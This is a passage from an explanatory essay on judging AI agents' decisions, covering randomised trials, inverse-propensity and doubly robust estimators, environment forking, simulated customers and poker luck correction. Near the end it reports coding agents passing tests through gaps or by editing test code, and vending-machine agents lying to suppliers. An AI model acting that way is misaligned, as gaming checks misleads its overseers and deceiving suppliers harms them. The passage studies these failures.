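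If an agent always takes the same action, more records of it can't show what would have happened otherwise. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) proves this for teams of AI agents in which one agent plans, others solve the problem and another checks the solution. Suppose every run in the log includes the checker. Leaving it out might never have mattered, or it might have ruined many answers. The log would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can determine which is true. Similarly, if a shop gives everybody the credit and keeps 78% of them, the credit might explain all of that retention or none of it.

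To learn more, the shop has to make an assumption about the alternative or find cases where somebody tried it. It can try the alternative on other customers, look for past cases where the agent chose it, or restore a saved copy of the situation and choose differently.

### Splitting customers at random

In a randomised trial, the shop tosses a coin for each customer with a late parcel and gives the credit only on heads. The toss doesn't depend on anything about the customer, so the two groups differ only by chance before the shop gives the credit. If their retention then differs by more than chance would explain, the credit caused the difference. Halperin and colleagues compared customers this way in their experiment on late Uber rides.

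The number of customers needed depends on the size of the effect. With *n* customers in each group and retention rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, so for an 80% chance of passing this test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. To detect a rise from 70% to 78%, the shop therefore needs

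n = 2.8² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.08² ≈ 467

That is about 470 customers per group, or 940 in all. A large retailer has that many late parcels in a few days, but a shop with 20 a month would need nearly four years.

A trial needs far more customers to detect a smaller effect. The credit keeps only three more customers in a hundred than the voucher, and detecting that difference takes about 3,130 customers per group. But the shop may not need to detect it. If a customer is worth $300, the credit has to keep ten more in a hundred than the voucher to justify its extra $30 cost. A trial designed to detect a difference that large needs only about 250 customers per group. It makes sense to work out which difference would change the decision before choosing the size of the trial.

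The trial measures the average effect of giving the credit to customers like these, but it can't show what the credit did for one customer. The credit might persuade 8 customers in 100 to stay and drive nobody away, or it might persuade 30 and drive away 22 who would otherwise have stayed. Retention is 78% with the credit and 70% without it in both cases, so even a trial with a million customers couldn't tell them apart.

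To judge whether the credit was a good bet, we need the average result for customers who match what the agent knew about this one. The agent may have known that this customer had ordered every month for five years, whereas the trial averages over everyone with a late parcel. The shop could run the trial on regular customers only, but each further detail used to narrow the group leaves fewer people to test, and some decisions are too unusual to have any comparable cases.

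The shop can also test the agent's judgment as a whole by sending half of the complaints to the agent and answering the other half automatically with the voucher. This shows whether the agent's choices are better on average than always giving the voucher, but not which individual choices were good.

Trials have practical limits too. If customers tell each other about the $40, those who got nothing may complain more than they otherwise would have, which spoils the comparison. Other actions, such as deleting production databases, are too harmful to assign at random.

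### Reusing the log

Agents often behave a little randomly, so an old log may already contain something like a trial. Suppose a shop's agent grants a credit in 25% of cases, chosen at random, and gives nothing in the rest. To estimate what would have happened if every customer had received the credit, the shop can count each customer who got one four times, once for herself and three times for customers who didn't.

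In general, let *S* be 1 if a customer got the credit and 0 if not, *p* the probability that the agent would give it to her, and *y* the result, here 1 if she stayed. Over *n* customers, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ S·y / p

This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, works because each customer has a probability *p* of entering the sum and counts 1/*p* times if she does. When *p* is 25%, her average contribution is 0.25 × 4*y* + 0.75 × 0 = *y*, which is what she would contribute if everyone got the credit.

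The weights affect the retention rate only when *p* varies because the agent favours some customers. Suppose half of 1,000 complaints come from regular customers, who get the credit 40% of the time, and half from new customers, who get it 10% of the time. The agent still gives the credit for 25% of complaints overall.

| | Regular customers | New customers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the credit | 200, of whom 180 stayed | 50, of whom 33 stayed | 250, of whom 213 stayed |
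| Got nothing | 300, of whom 252 stayed | 450, of whom 252 stayed | 750, of whom 504 stayed |

A simple comparison gives 85.2% retention with the credit and 67.2% without it, a difference of 18 points. Most of that difference exists because the agent gave more credits to regular customers, who tend to stay anyway. With weighting, each regular customer who got a credit counts 2.5 times and each new one 10 times, so the estimate is (2.5 × 180 + 10 × 33) / 1,000 = 78%. The same calculation for customers who got no credit gives 70%, so the real effect is 8 points.

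Large weights make the estimate less reliable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which deals with evaluating language-model systems, gives the usual formula for the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 250 customers who got credits give an estimate only as precise as 160 equally weighted customers would. If the agent had given credits to just 1% of new customers, about five would have received them, and each would count 100 times. The whole group of 205 would then give an estimate only as precise as about 20 equally weighted customers would.

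### Adding a prediction

The shop could instead train a model to predict who would stay after a credit, but the model may be wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two methods. If *m* is the predicted result for a customer who gets the credit, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ m + (S/p) × (y − m) ]

The estimate starts with a prediction for everybody. Where the agent gave the credit, the shop can see how wrong the prediction was. The second term uses these errors, weighted as before, to correct the total. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

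For the 1,000 complaints, the correct predictions are 90% for regular customers and 66% for new ones. Suppose a careless model predicts 85% for everyone, and a careless analyst assumes that everyone had a 25% chance of a credit. The estimates are then:

| | Correct probabilities | 25% assumed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 78% | 78% |
| 85% predicted for everyone | 78% | 85.2% |

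An error in one part doesn't bias the estimate, but errors in both bring back the misleading figure from the simple comparison. The longer *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) works out how errors in both parts affect the estimate. An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise, and the weights can still be very large.

### Where logs fail

None of these formulas can recover the result of an action the agent never tried. If the agent never gives new customers a credit, *p* is zero and there is nobody to reweight. The doubly robust estimate then depends entirely on the prediction, which is made without any data on new customers who received a credit. Many companies set their agents to be as predictable as possible, which is sensible for customers but leaves little variation in the log to learn from.

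Another common problem is that nobody recorded the probabilities. They are harder to recover for a language-model agent than for the simpler systems Dudík and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that a past policy can usually be modeled well. The developer may not reveal the probabilities, or may have withdrawn the model. The shop can estimate *p* from how often the agent gave credits to similar customers, but only if it knows which details the agent was responding to. If the agent gave more credits to people who sounded angry, and the log doesn't include their messages, the weights will be wrong.

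Free text makes the estimate much harder, because an agent's action is often a message of a hundred words, and a new agent will almost never write the same one. The shop can sort messages by whether they offer a credit, a voucher or nothing, but then it can't separate the effect of the credit from that of the warm apology that usually came with it.

To estimate from an old agent's log how a new agent would do, evaluators weight each step by the new agent's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old agent's. These weights multiply over a whole conversation. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the conversation gets a weight of about a million. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured these ratios on four benchmarks, including a simulated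 web shop, and found they spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the estimates could at least put agents in the right order. For most of the comparisons, they took a new agent and made worse versions of it by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. They used another agent's logs to rank the versions, then compared the ranking with the results of running them. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse, inverse-propensity weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust method −0.15. So the standard methods tended to rank the worse agents higher, even though the researchers had supplied probabilities that a company usually wouldn't have.

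The paper's own method averaged 0.82. It uses the logs to train a "world model", which predicts how the environment would respond to each action, and then lets the new agent act inside it. This is an improvement, but it falls well short of judging a credit. Most comparisons involved only five versions, and an agent that acts at random half the time is easy to tell from one that doesn't. The score also measures only how well the method orders the versions, while estimating expected gain requires the size of the difference between them.

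### Restoring the environment and playing on

Unlike a customer, a software project on a test machine can be returned to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted. In a method called forking, an evaluator saves that state, lets the agent finish, then restores the state and has the agent take a different action and finish again. Xu and colleagues did a simple version by running the same tasks with and without certain steps. They used the results to train a program that decides when to skip a step. On a set of mathematics problems, skipping the checker when the program approved reduced token use by 25.1% and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.4%. The checker had evidently been making some correct answers wrong, which an evaluator could not have learned from the original log.

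Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use forks to train coding agents. An agent gets a software issue and up to 50 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. Its score R is 1 if the final patch passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it fails. The method picks up to four steps at which the agent was unsure what to do, with a preference for edits over mere reading. At each one it restores the project, has the agent sample a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The credit for the original action is

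R(original run) − R(forked run)

In one run, the agent was fixing a numerical bug and read the test file at its third step. It found the relevant tolerance and its patch passed. In the fork it read the documentation instead, never found the tolerance and failed, so reading the test file scored 1 − 0 = 1. In another run, the agent made a typo in an error message and failed. In the fork it made a slightly different edit and passed, so the edit with the typo scored 0 − 1 = −1.

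Averaging over many forks from the same step estimates the expected score after the chosen action minus the expected score after the alternatives. This difference has the same form as expected gain over the baseline, where V is passing the tests and *b* is the agent's other likely actions. A single pair of runs is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have been luckier in one of them. Li and colleagues also caution that one pair doesn't establish what an action contributed.

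They used the differences to train a model with 14 billion parameters and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from which METR's maintainers reviewed patches. The model solved 41.7% of the issues. Ordinary training, which gives every step in a run the same credit, reached 36.7% in the same time on the same machine. A full training run took 321 hours of processor time, including 133 for forking, compared with 188 for the standard ordinary run. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when saving, restoring and replaying took four times as long.

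Better training is indirect evidence that the differences measure something useful, and a control experiment strengthens that evidence. Li and colleagues also used forks to find successful runs and trained on those in place of the failed originals. With equal processor time, this reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% when using the forks to score the original actions and 33.3% with no forks. So the benefit of scoring didn't come only from having more good runs to imitate.

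### Replaying only some decisions

Forking every decision is wasteful when most hardly affect the result. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaying a random selection of decisions and predicting the rest. The agents in the study answer questions like "In which city was the founder of this museum born?", which require linking several passages. An agent can search, read a passage, check a claim or give its answer. It scores 1 only if the answer is right and it cites all the supporting evidence.

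For each decision, a model first predicts the credit *d*. The method then replays the decision with a known probability *q*, which is never below 5%. A replay runs both the agent's action and an alternative from the same saved state, and *D* is the difference between their scores. With *S* equal to 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not, the estimated credit is

d + (S/q) × (D − d)

This is the doubly robust formula again, but now the evaluator chooses the probabilities and can record them exactly. That removes the worst weakness of old logs if the record is accurate. If the recorded probability is 5% but the real one was 10%, the correction is twice as large as it should be, and the estimate is on average as far off as the prediction alone, but in the opposite direction.

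The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can fall far outside the possible range. Suppose the predicted credit is 0.3, the chance of a replay is 5%, and the replay shows that the alternative succeeded where the agent's action failed, so D = −1. The estimated credit is 0.3 + 20 × (−1.3) = −25.7, although the true credit can't be below −1. This does little harm in training, which averages over thousands of decisions, but it makes the estimate unsuitable for judging a single decision.

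Meng and colleagues checked the method in a small artificial world where they could calculate the true credit of 2,000 decisions by working through every possible future. The predictions alone had a typical error of 0.116. Correcting them with replays and averaging over 256 repetitions reduced the error to 0.067. Very few methods for scoring an agent's decisions have been tested against known answers. This one passed, though with far more repetitions than anyone would run in practice.

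On real questions, agents trained this way gave a correct and fully supported answer 56.71% of the time on the HotpotQA benchmark and 36.82% on MuSiQue. That was 4.19 and 3.86 points better than a method that had the same access to replays but didn't correct its predictions in this way. The advantage built up over many rounds of training, and after a single round on identical data it was too small to distinguish from zero. For the same amount of ordinary experience, the method needed about twice as much computation as training without replays. At the largest computing budget that Meng and colleagues compared on MuSiQue, replaying decisions with equal probability did better than their selective rule.

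### A fork knows too much

Restoring the environment also restores facts that the agent had no way of knowing. Jill, the doctor choosing between three drugs, gave the safe drug B because she couldn't tell whether A or C would kill her patient. If an evaluator could restore that patient and give him A, he would recover completely. Jill's choice would score 40 − 50 = −10 however often the evaluator repeated the fork, and she would look like a bad doctor.

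The formula for expected gain averages over every situation that fits what the agent knew, and a single saved state is only one of them. Meng and colleagues point out that a fork from one saved state measures credit for that state, while credit relative to what the agent had seen requires averaging over the states consistent with the same history. For Jill, half the forks would have to start with a patient whom A kills. With just one saved state, an evaluator can find out only which action would have worked better on that occasion.

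Sometimes people want to know what a different action would have done on one particular occasion. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) describes an operator who asks an agent to configure a mobile network and later wonders what a different request would have done. If the operator ran the new request today, the result would also reflect today's conditions. The paper's method instead infers the original conditions from the recorded results, then runs the new request under those conditions in a simplified simulation of the network.

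The "real" network in their tests was a more detailed simulation, so they could rerun it with the same random events and see the true answer. Their method used only the simplified simulation, but its average error for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the detailed one. What happened the first time is therefore useful evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The same is true of customers. If a credit never drives anyone away, someone who left after getting one would also have left without it. But nobody can model how disappointed customers behave as well as engineers can model radio signals.

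### What nobody can restore

Even software is difficult to restore perfectly. Some tests depend on the time zone or the order in which they run, and others download packages that may change between runs. Li and colleagues ran each task's reference solution three times and discarded the task if the results differed, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one source and 9.4% from another. They also froze the packages and replayed recorded website responses. Meng and colleagues checked nearly 40,000 restorations on their two main tasks and found no mismatches, but their agents only searched a fixed collection of passages on a local machine.

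A company can restore its own database, but it cannot undo the effect of a message that a customer has already read. It also cannot restore a market after a large order has moved the price, because other traders have seen the order and acted on it. An evaluator could replay the recorded prices, but if the alternative was to place no order, those prices are wrong from the moment the original order was placed. Meng and colleagues accept that live services and irreversible actions must be isolated or replaced with a reproducible imitation.

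For customer service, the usual imitation is a language model that plays the customer, as in τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers, and with some of them the agent's success rate reached 77.8%.

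This may be because GPT-4o wrote differently from people when it played the customer. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and to make fewer accusations than people did. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling a model more about how people behave made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

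The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who used different customer models in two branches could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the agent's action.

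Seshadri and colleagues also had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's overall success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With Americans the overall rate was close to that, at 45.2%, but the results differed more within groups of tasks. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern would appear with any new group of customers, because they sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that failed a task all five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on it next time.

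The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. Simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points across levels of difficulty for speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that relied on simulated customers would misjudge its agent's decisions more for the second group, whom the agent also served worse.

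Comparing two branches removes some of these errors. Suppose simulated customers are ten percentage points more likely to stay than real ones, whatever the agent does. If 88% stay with the credit and 80% stay without it, the difference is still the correct 8 points. But the simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were unusually forgiving when things went wrong. If such customers stay 80% of the time with the credit and 78% without it, the difference shrinks to 2 points and the credit looks almost useless. Forks with simulated customers are therefore likely to understate the harm of treating people badly.

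(The people in both studies were playing a part as well, with no parcel or money of their own at stake. Real customers may be more impatient still.)

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. A shop could similarly use forks to drop the clearly bad gestures, then test the remaining two or three in a randomised trial.

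### The difference between two test results

A fork can supply the baseline and, with enough repetition, the average, but it doesn't supply V. It subtracts one score from another, and if the scores are wrong, the difference may be wrong too. Write each score as the true value plus an error:

score(a) − score(b) = [V(a) − V(b)] + [error(a) − error(b)]

The test's errors cancel only if they are the same size in both branches. Suppose the shop forks the late-parcel case, giving the customer a credit in one branch and a voucher in the other, and scores each branch by whether the gesture reached the right account. Both score 1, so the difference is 0. A thousand more forks would give the same result without showing which gesture was better.

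The same happens with code. If the agent writes a clean patch in one branch and a patch that no maintainer would accept in the other, and both pass the tests, the choice between them gets no credit. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, so this must be common. The coding agents that Li and colleagues trained could also learn to pass the tests in ways that nobody wants, because a patch that exploits a gap in the tests to pass scores 1 and an honest attempt that fails scores 0. The fork then records the exploit as the better decision.

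Li and colleagues looked for patches that changed the testing code and counted them as failures. These patches made up 6.6% of the failures after training with forks and 6.7% after ordinary training, so forking did almost nothing to discourage agents from interfering with the tests.

When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels from the program that checks answers, their method's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 36.82% to 30.21%, almost the same as for the method without the statistical correction. The correction accounts for decisions that nobody replayed, but it can't fix a wrong score on a replay. They expect wrong scores to be the main way their method would fail in real use.

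Tests on τ-bench show how large such errors can be. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded and compared their answers with the benchmark's automatic score. The participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the passed ones to be failures or only partial successes. The participants weren't always right, since a customer can be pleased with a refund that the rules forbid. But scoring forks by the database would often favor a different action than scoring them by the customer's judgment.

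An evaluator can reduce the problem by having someone read both branches, especially when both pass. This is impossible in training, where Li and colleagues' method creates up to 96,000 forks per run. For one disputed decision, a maintainer may need only an hour to read a few pairs of patches.

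## How can luck be taken out of the score?

A score can measure the right thing and still mostly reflect luck. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

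Evaluators can get a clear answer from fewer trials by subtracting an estimate of the luck, or by exposing both alternatives to the same luck.

### A correction that averages zero

Suppose an agent takes a bet that wins $100 with probability 60% and loses $100 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = $20 on average, so taking it was better than declining. But the score after one bet is either +100 or −100. To remove the luck, the evaluator estimates the value *u* of each possible result and calculates

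corrected score = result + (average of *u* before the event − *u* of what happened)

If the estimates are exact, a win scores 100 + (20 − 100) = 20 and a loss scores −100 + (20 + 100) = 20.

The term in brackets averages zero for any choice of *u*, because *u* of what happened is, on average, the average of *u*. A bad estimate therefore makes the scores noisier but doesn't shift their average:

| Estimated value of a win and a loss | Score after a win | Score after a loss | Average score |
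|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −100 (exact) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| +50 and −50 (too small) | 60 | −40 | 20 |
| −100 and +100 (backwards) | 180 | −220 | 20 |

The backwards estimate is worse than no correction, because it doubles the distance between a win and a loss, but it is still right on average.

Wrong probabilities are more dangerous. An evaluator who thinks the odds are even will calculate an average of 0 instead of 20, and the corrected score will be 0 whether the bet wins or loses. The bet will look worthless, and because the scores agree, that conclusion will look very reliable.

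### AIVAT

In the poker game that Burch and colleagues studied, two players each hold private cards and bet as public cards appear. Good players choose partly at random, because predictable betting would give away their cards. A player can therefore be lucky both in the cards and in the random choices the two players make.

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", corrects for the cards and for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Knowing a strategy means knowing the probability of each action in each situation. The score for one hand is

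AIVAT = Σ *w*(*c*) · V(*c*) + Σ over events [ Σ *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*) − *u*(*x*\*) ]

The first sum replaces the chips won with an average over every set of private cards *c* that the known player could have held. V(*c*) is the result with those cards, and *w*(*c*) is how likely they are, given how that player acted. The second sum has one correction for each deal of cards and each choice by a known player. In each correction, *x* is each thing that could have happened, *p*(*x*) is its probability, and *x*\* is what did happen. The estimates *u* also average over the known player's possible private cards.

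Both parts are right on average. The opponent can't see the known player's cards, so they would have been equally likely to act the same way whatever those cards were. The evaluator can therefore average over the possible cards without knowing the opponent's strategy. Each correction averages zero for the same reason as in the bet, so their sum does too. AIVAT doesn't correct for the choices of players with unknown strategies because it has no probabilities for those choices.

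Burch and colleagues value this property partly because players can't raise their average score by adapting to the scoring method.

For no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT used value estimates from a simplified game that didn't distinguish between most combinations of cards. Even so, it reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 chips per hand. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.29, which saves about a third of the hands. Most of the saving therefore depends on knowing how at least one player chooses actions.

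### Estimates chosen after the results

A bad value estimate leaves the average score unchanged only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. Suppose the bet wins, and the evaluator then sets *u* to −1,000 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average of *u* is −600, so the corrected score is 100 + (−600 + 1,000) = 500. If the evaluator had chosen these estimates before the bet, a loss would have scored −700, and the average would still be 20. But an evaluator who chooses them after a win gets the 500 with no risk of the −700.

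In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) scored 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against human professionals, using value estimates fitted to those same hands. One set of estimates showed all 14 players winning by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because every chip one player wins is a chip another loses. With other sets, they could make each player appear to have won or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way.

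Kim and Sandholm stress that the original analysis of Pluribus was correct. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in chips (standard error 8.8), but after the AIVAT correction for luck, its result was a win of 4.8 (standard error 2.5). Because this kind of correction can turn a loss into a win, readers need to know that nobody tuned it to the data.

Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands whose value estimates were uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with the raw chip count, and by 43% compared with their unweighted version, which was noisier than the raw count. The weighting may introduce a small bias.

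### Language models at the poker table

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program. After AIVAT's corrections for luck, GPT-5.4 had lost 17.84 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 20.35. In actual chips, they had won 29.05 and 20.94 per 100 hands, well above the 5 or so that strong professionals win.

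For GPT-5.4, the calculation was

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84

The language model's winnings, averaged over the cards the program could have held, are 5.52. Luck in the cards accounts for 9.59, and luck in the program's choices accounts for 13.77. Provost and colleagues know their own program's strategy but not the language model's, so the score still includes luck in the model's choices.

The model fees came to $5,208. GPT-5.4 accounted for $1,915 of that and took 636 hours. Without AIVAT, the same precision would have required about ten times as many hands. For GPT-5.4, that would have cost roughly $19,000 and, at the same speed, taken almost nine months.

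Even with AIVAT, 5,000 hands weren't enough to rank the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 and Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, with standard errors of 3.0 and 4.4, so the difference could easily be chance. Larger differences do show up. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's corrected losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 when it was given guidance written by expert players. Luck had moved GPT-5.4's raw score by 47, about six times the size of this improvement.

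### Stopping early

An evaluator who pays for every hand will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But checking an ordinary confidence interval after every hand creates thousands of chances for a false result by luck. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 matches in which neither player had an advantage, and stopped each one if the 95% interval excluded zero. The interval falsely indicated an advantage in 61% of the matches.

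Their method combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value throughout the match. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time. The value estimates can also improve during play, as long as the estimates for each hand use only earlier hands. This rule avoids the problem that Kim and Sandholm found.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents. They needed a median of about 57 corrected hands to estimate an agent's average result to within half a big blind per hand. None of the 15 runs reached that precision with raw scores, though each lasted 4,028 to 5,000 hands. At the $0.07 to $0.30 per hand they cite, 57 hands cost between $4 and $17, while 5,000 cost between $350 and $1,500. Estimating the average to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands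 with raw scores as with corrected ones.

But half a big blind per hand is 50 big blinds per 100 hands, more than ten times the difference between GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.6. A match this short can only separate players of very different strength. The interval is also approximate. In resampled matches with no real advantage, it wrongly excluded zero about 12% of the time on corrected scores, instead of the intended 5%.

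With a stricter interval designed to give an exact guarantee, the median saving shrank from 74 times to 1.37 times. The half-width of that interval after *t* hands can't be smaller than

4B · ln(2/α) / *t*

where B is the largest amount a single hand can win or lose and α is the permitted error rate. With B = 200 big blinds and α = 5%, this is about 2,951 / *t*. The evaluator therefore needs at least 2,951 hands to get within one big blind, no matter how much luck AIVAT has removed.

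### The same luck for both alternatives

Suppose a second bet always pays $10 more than the first, whether it wins or loses. If each bet has its own coin toss, the second can finish $210 ahead, $10 ahead or $190 behind. If both depend on the same toss, it finishes $10 ahead every time. In general,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

so sharing the luck makes the comparison more precise when the same events tend to help both alternatives. It can also backfire. If one bet wins on heads and the other on tails, using the same toss for both doubles the variance of the difference.

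Language models use random numbers to choose their words, and an evaluator can give two models the same ones. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this and reached the same conclusions as with separate random numbers, using up to 75% fewer samples. They expect the largest benefit when the models are similar, such as two versions of the same model. In simulations, however, evaluators usually give each alternative its own random numbers and record them mainly so that others can reproduce the run, according to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025).

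*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives the runs it compares the same luck in a task closer to ordinary office work. An agent handles refunds, cancellations and address changes in a simulated back office where tools sometimes fail. Two runs may call different tools in a different sequence, so the simulator ties the random draw for each possible failure to an event, such as the second attempt to refund a particular order. If both runs reach that event, they get the same draw.

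Sakib calls the fraction of the score's variance that comes from such events the "luck share", λ. Giving two runs the same events reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by that fraction, so if λ is one half, the evaluator needs half as many pairs of runs. But repeating the same events makes an estimate of one agent's average score less precise, because the agent faces only one set of failures. If λ is one half, eight runs with the same failures give only as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent runs.

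### Editing the record

A simulator can repeat the same random events, as a fork does, but the real world can't. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a counterfactual world model, which takes the record of what happened and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. An ordinary world model simulates a new future instead.

One test of the idea used the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player avoids obstacles that appear at random. If an ordinary model is used to predict what would have happened had the dinosaur jumped, it may generate different obstacles. The counterfactual model is meant to keep the original obstacles and change only what the dinosaur does.

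Kim and colleagues use these predictions to train agents, not to grade them. At each step, their method takes the real run and *m* − 1 edited versions in which the agent chooses its actions afresh. If G_j is the total reward of run *j* from that step on, then

credit_j = G_j − average G of the other *m* − 1 runs

update = (1/*m*) · Σ credit_j · z_j

where z_j is the direction in which to adjust the agent to make the action in run *j* more likely. The full estimate adds up the updates from every step, with later ones discounted if the task calls for it.

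This estimate is right on average if the random events are independent of each other across steps and of the agent's random choices, and if their probabilities don't change as the agent learns. The edited runs must also have exactly the right probabilities, and the agent's choices in them must be newly drawn. If the model is imperfect, the bias is at most proportional to the model's average error in predicting the reward.

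For training, the model only needs to find a mechanism that gives events the right probabilities, even if it isn't the true one. That isn't enough to judge a single decision, because mechanisms with the same probabilities can give different predictions of what a particular customer would have done.

Kim and colleagues prove that the counterfactual model can be easier to learn when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. In the dinosaur game, an ordinary model has to learn which obstacles tend to appear, whereas the counterfactual one can read them from the record. They also prove that, with exact predictions, editing gives a less noisy estimate than new simulations if

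σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(*m* + 4)) · σ_inter

Here σ_luck measures how much random events change the reward regardless of what the agent does, and σ_inter measures how much they change the advantage of one action over another. With four runs, σ_luck has to be at least 3.8 times σ_inter. If a courier strike makes all customers equally likely to leave, whatever the shop offers, its effect counts as luck and editing removes it. If the credit works only during a strike, the strike also changes which action is better, and editing can't remove that effect.

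In the dinosaur game, the counterfactual model reproduced the obstacles with about a quarter of the ordinary model's error. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of the obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model's results varied so much across 15 training runs that this difference could be due to chance.

### Which agent tasks qualify?

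Both approaches need a payoff at the end of each run. Subtracting luck also requires known probabilities, and editing the record requires a good model of the environment. In poker, chips are the payoff, and the probabilities are known because the deck is known. Sakib's back office also has a payoff and known probabilities, since a target state determines success and the researcher set the failure rates.

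A shop with real customers can only partly meet them. If it assigns complaints to its agents at random, it can correct for differences in the customers each agent gets. Suppose half of all complaints come from regular customers, of whom 84% stay without any gesture, compared with 56% of new customers. An agent that gets 520 regulars in 1,000 complaints, 20 more than expected, can be expected to keep 20 × (0.84 − 0.56) = 5.6 more customers, so the shop should subtract 5.6 from its total. The percentages should come from earlier records, for the reason Kim and Sandholm give.

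This correction removes only about 9% of the variance, because the shop's records don't include most of what makes a customer stay or leave. AIVAT typically removed about 98% of the variance in the poker matches that Li and colleagues analysed.

A counterfactual model would have trouble with customers too. A customer's response to a voucher she never got is what Kim and colleagues call hidden noise, like "a gamble that was not played". The model can only estimate it from the probabilities, as an ordinary simulator would. A customer's loyalty also lasts from one message to the next, which violates the assumption that chance events are independent from step to step.

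### A score without luck still needs a price

Suppose the shop could remove luck completely, and the payoff is 1 if the customer stays and 0 if she leaves. Every $40 credit would then score exactly 0.78 and every $10 voucher exactly 0.75, the probabilities of staying assumed in the late-parcel example. Whether the difference justifies the extra $30 still depends on what a customer is worth. Removing luck doesn't determine that value, because it only averages the payoff the evaluator has chosen.

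Correcting for luck also removes risk from the score. The bet that loses $100 four times in ten gets the same corrected score as a certain gain of $20, so an evaluator who cares about the difference has to include it in V before correcting the score. And if the payoff rewards bad conduct, the corrected score will only measure that reward more precisely. Correcting the vending-machine agents' bank balances would give a better estimate of how much they earn by lying to their suppliers.

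## Can reviewers, human or AI, judge a decision without being swayed by its result?

When a decision's result has no numerical value that an evaluator could correct for luck, a reviewer has to judge the decision from the record. The reviewer often knows the result, too. If a customer who got the $40 credit leaves anyway, the reviewer may mark the agent down, even if the credit was the best choice at the time.

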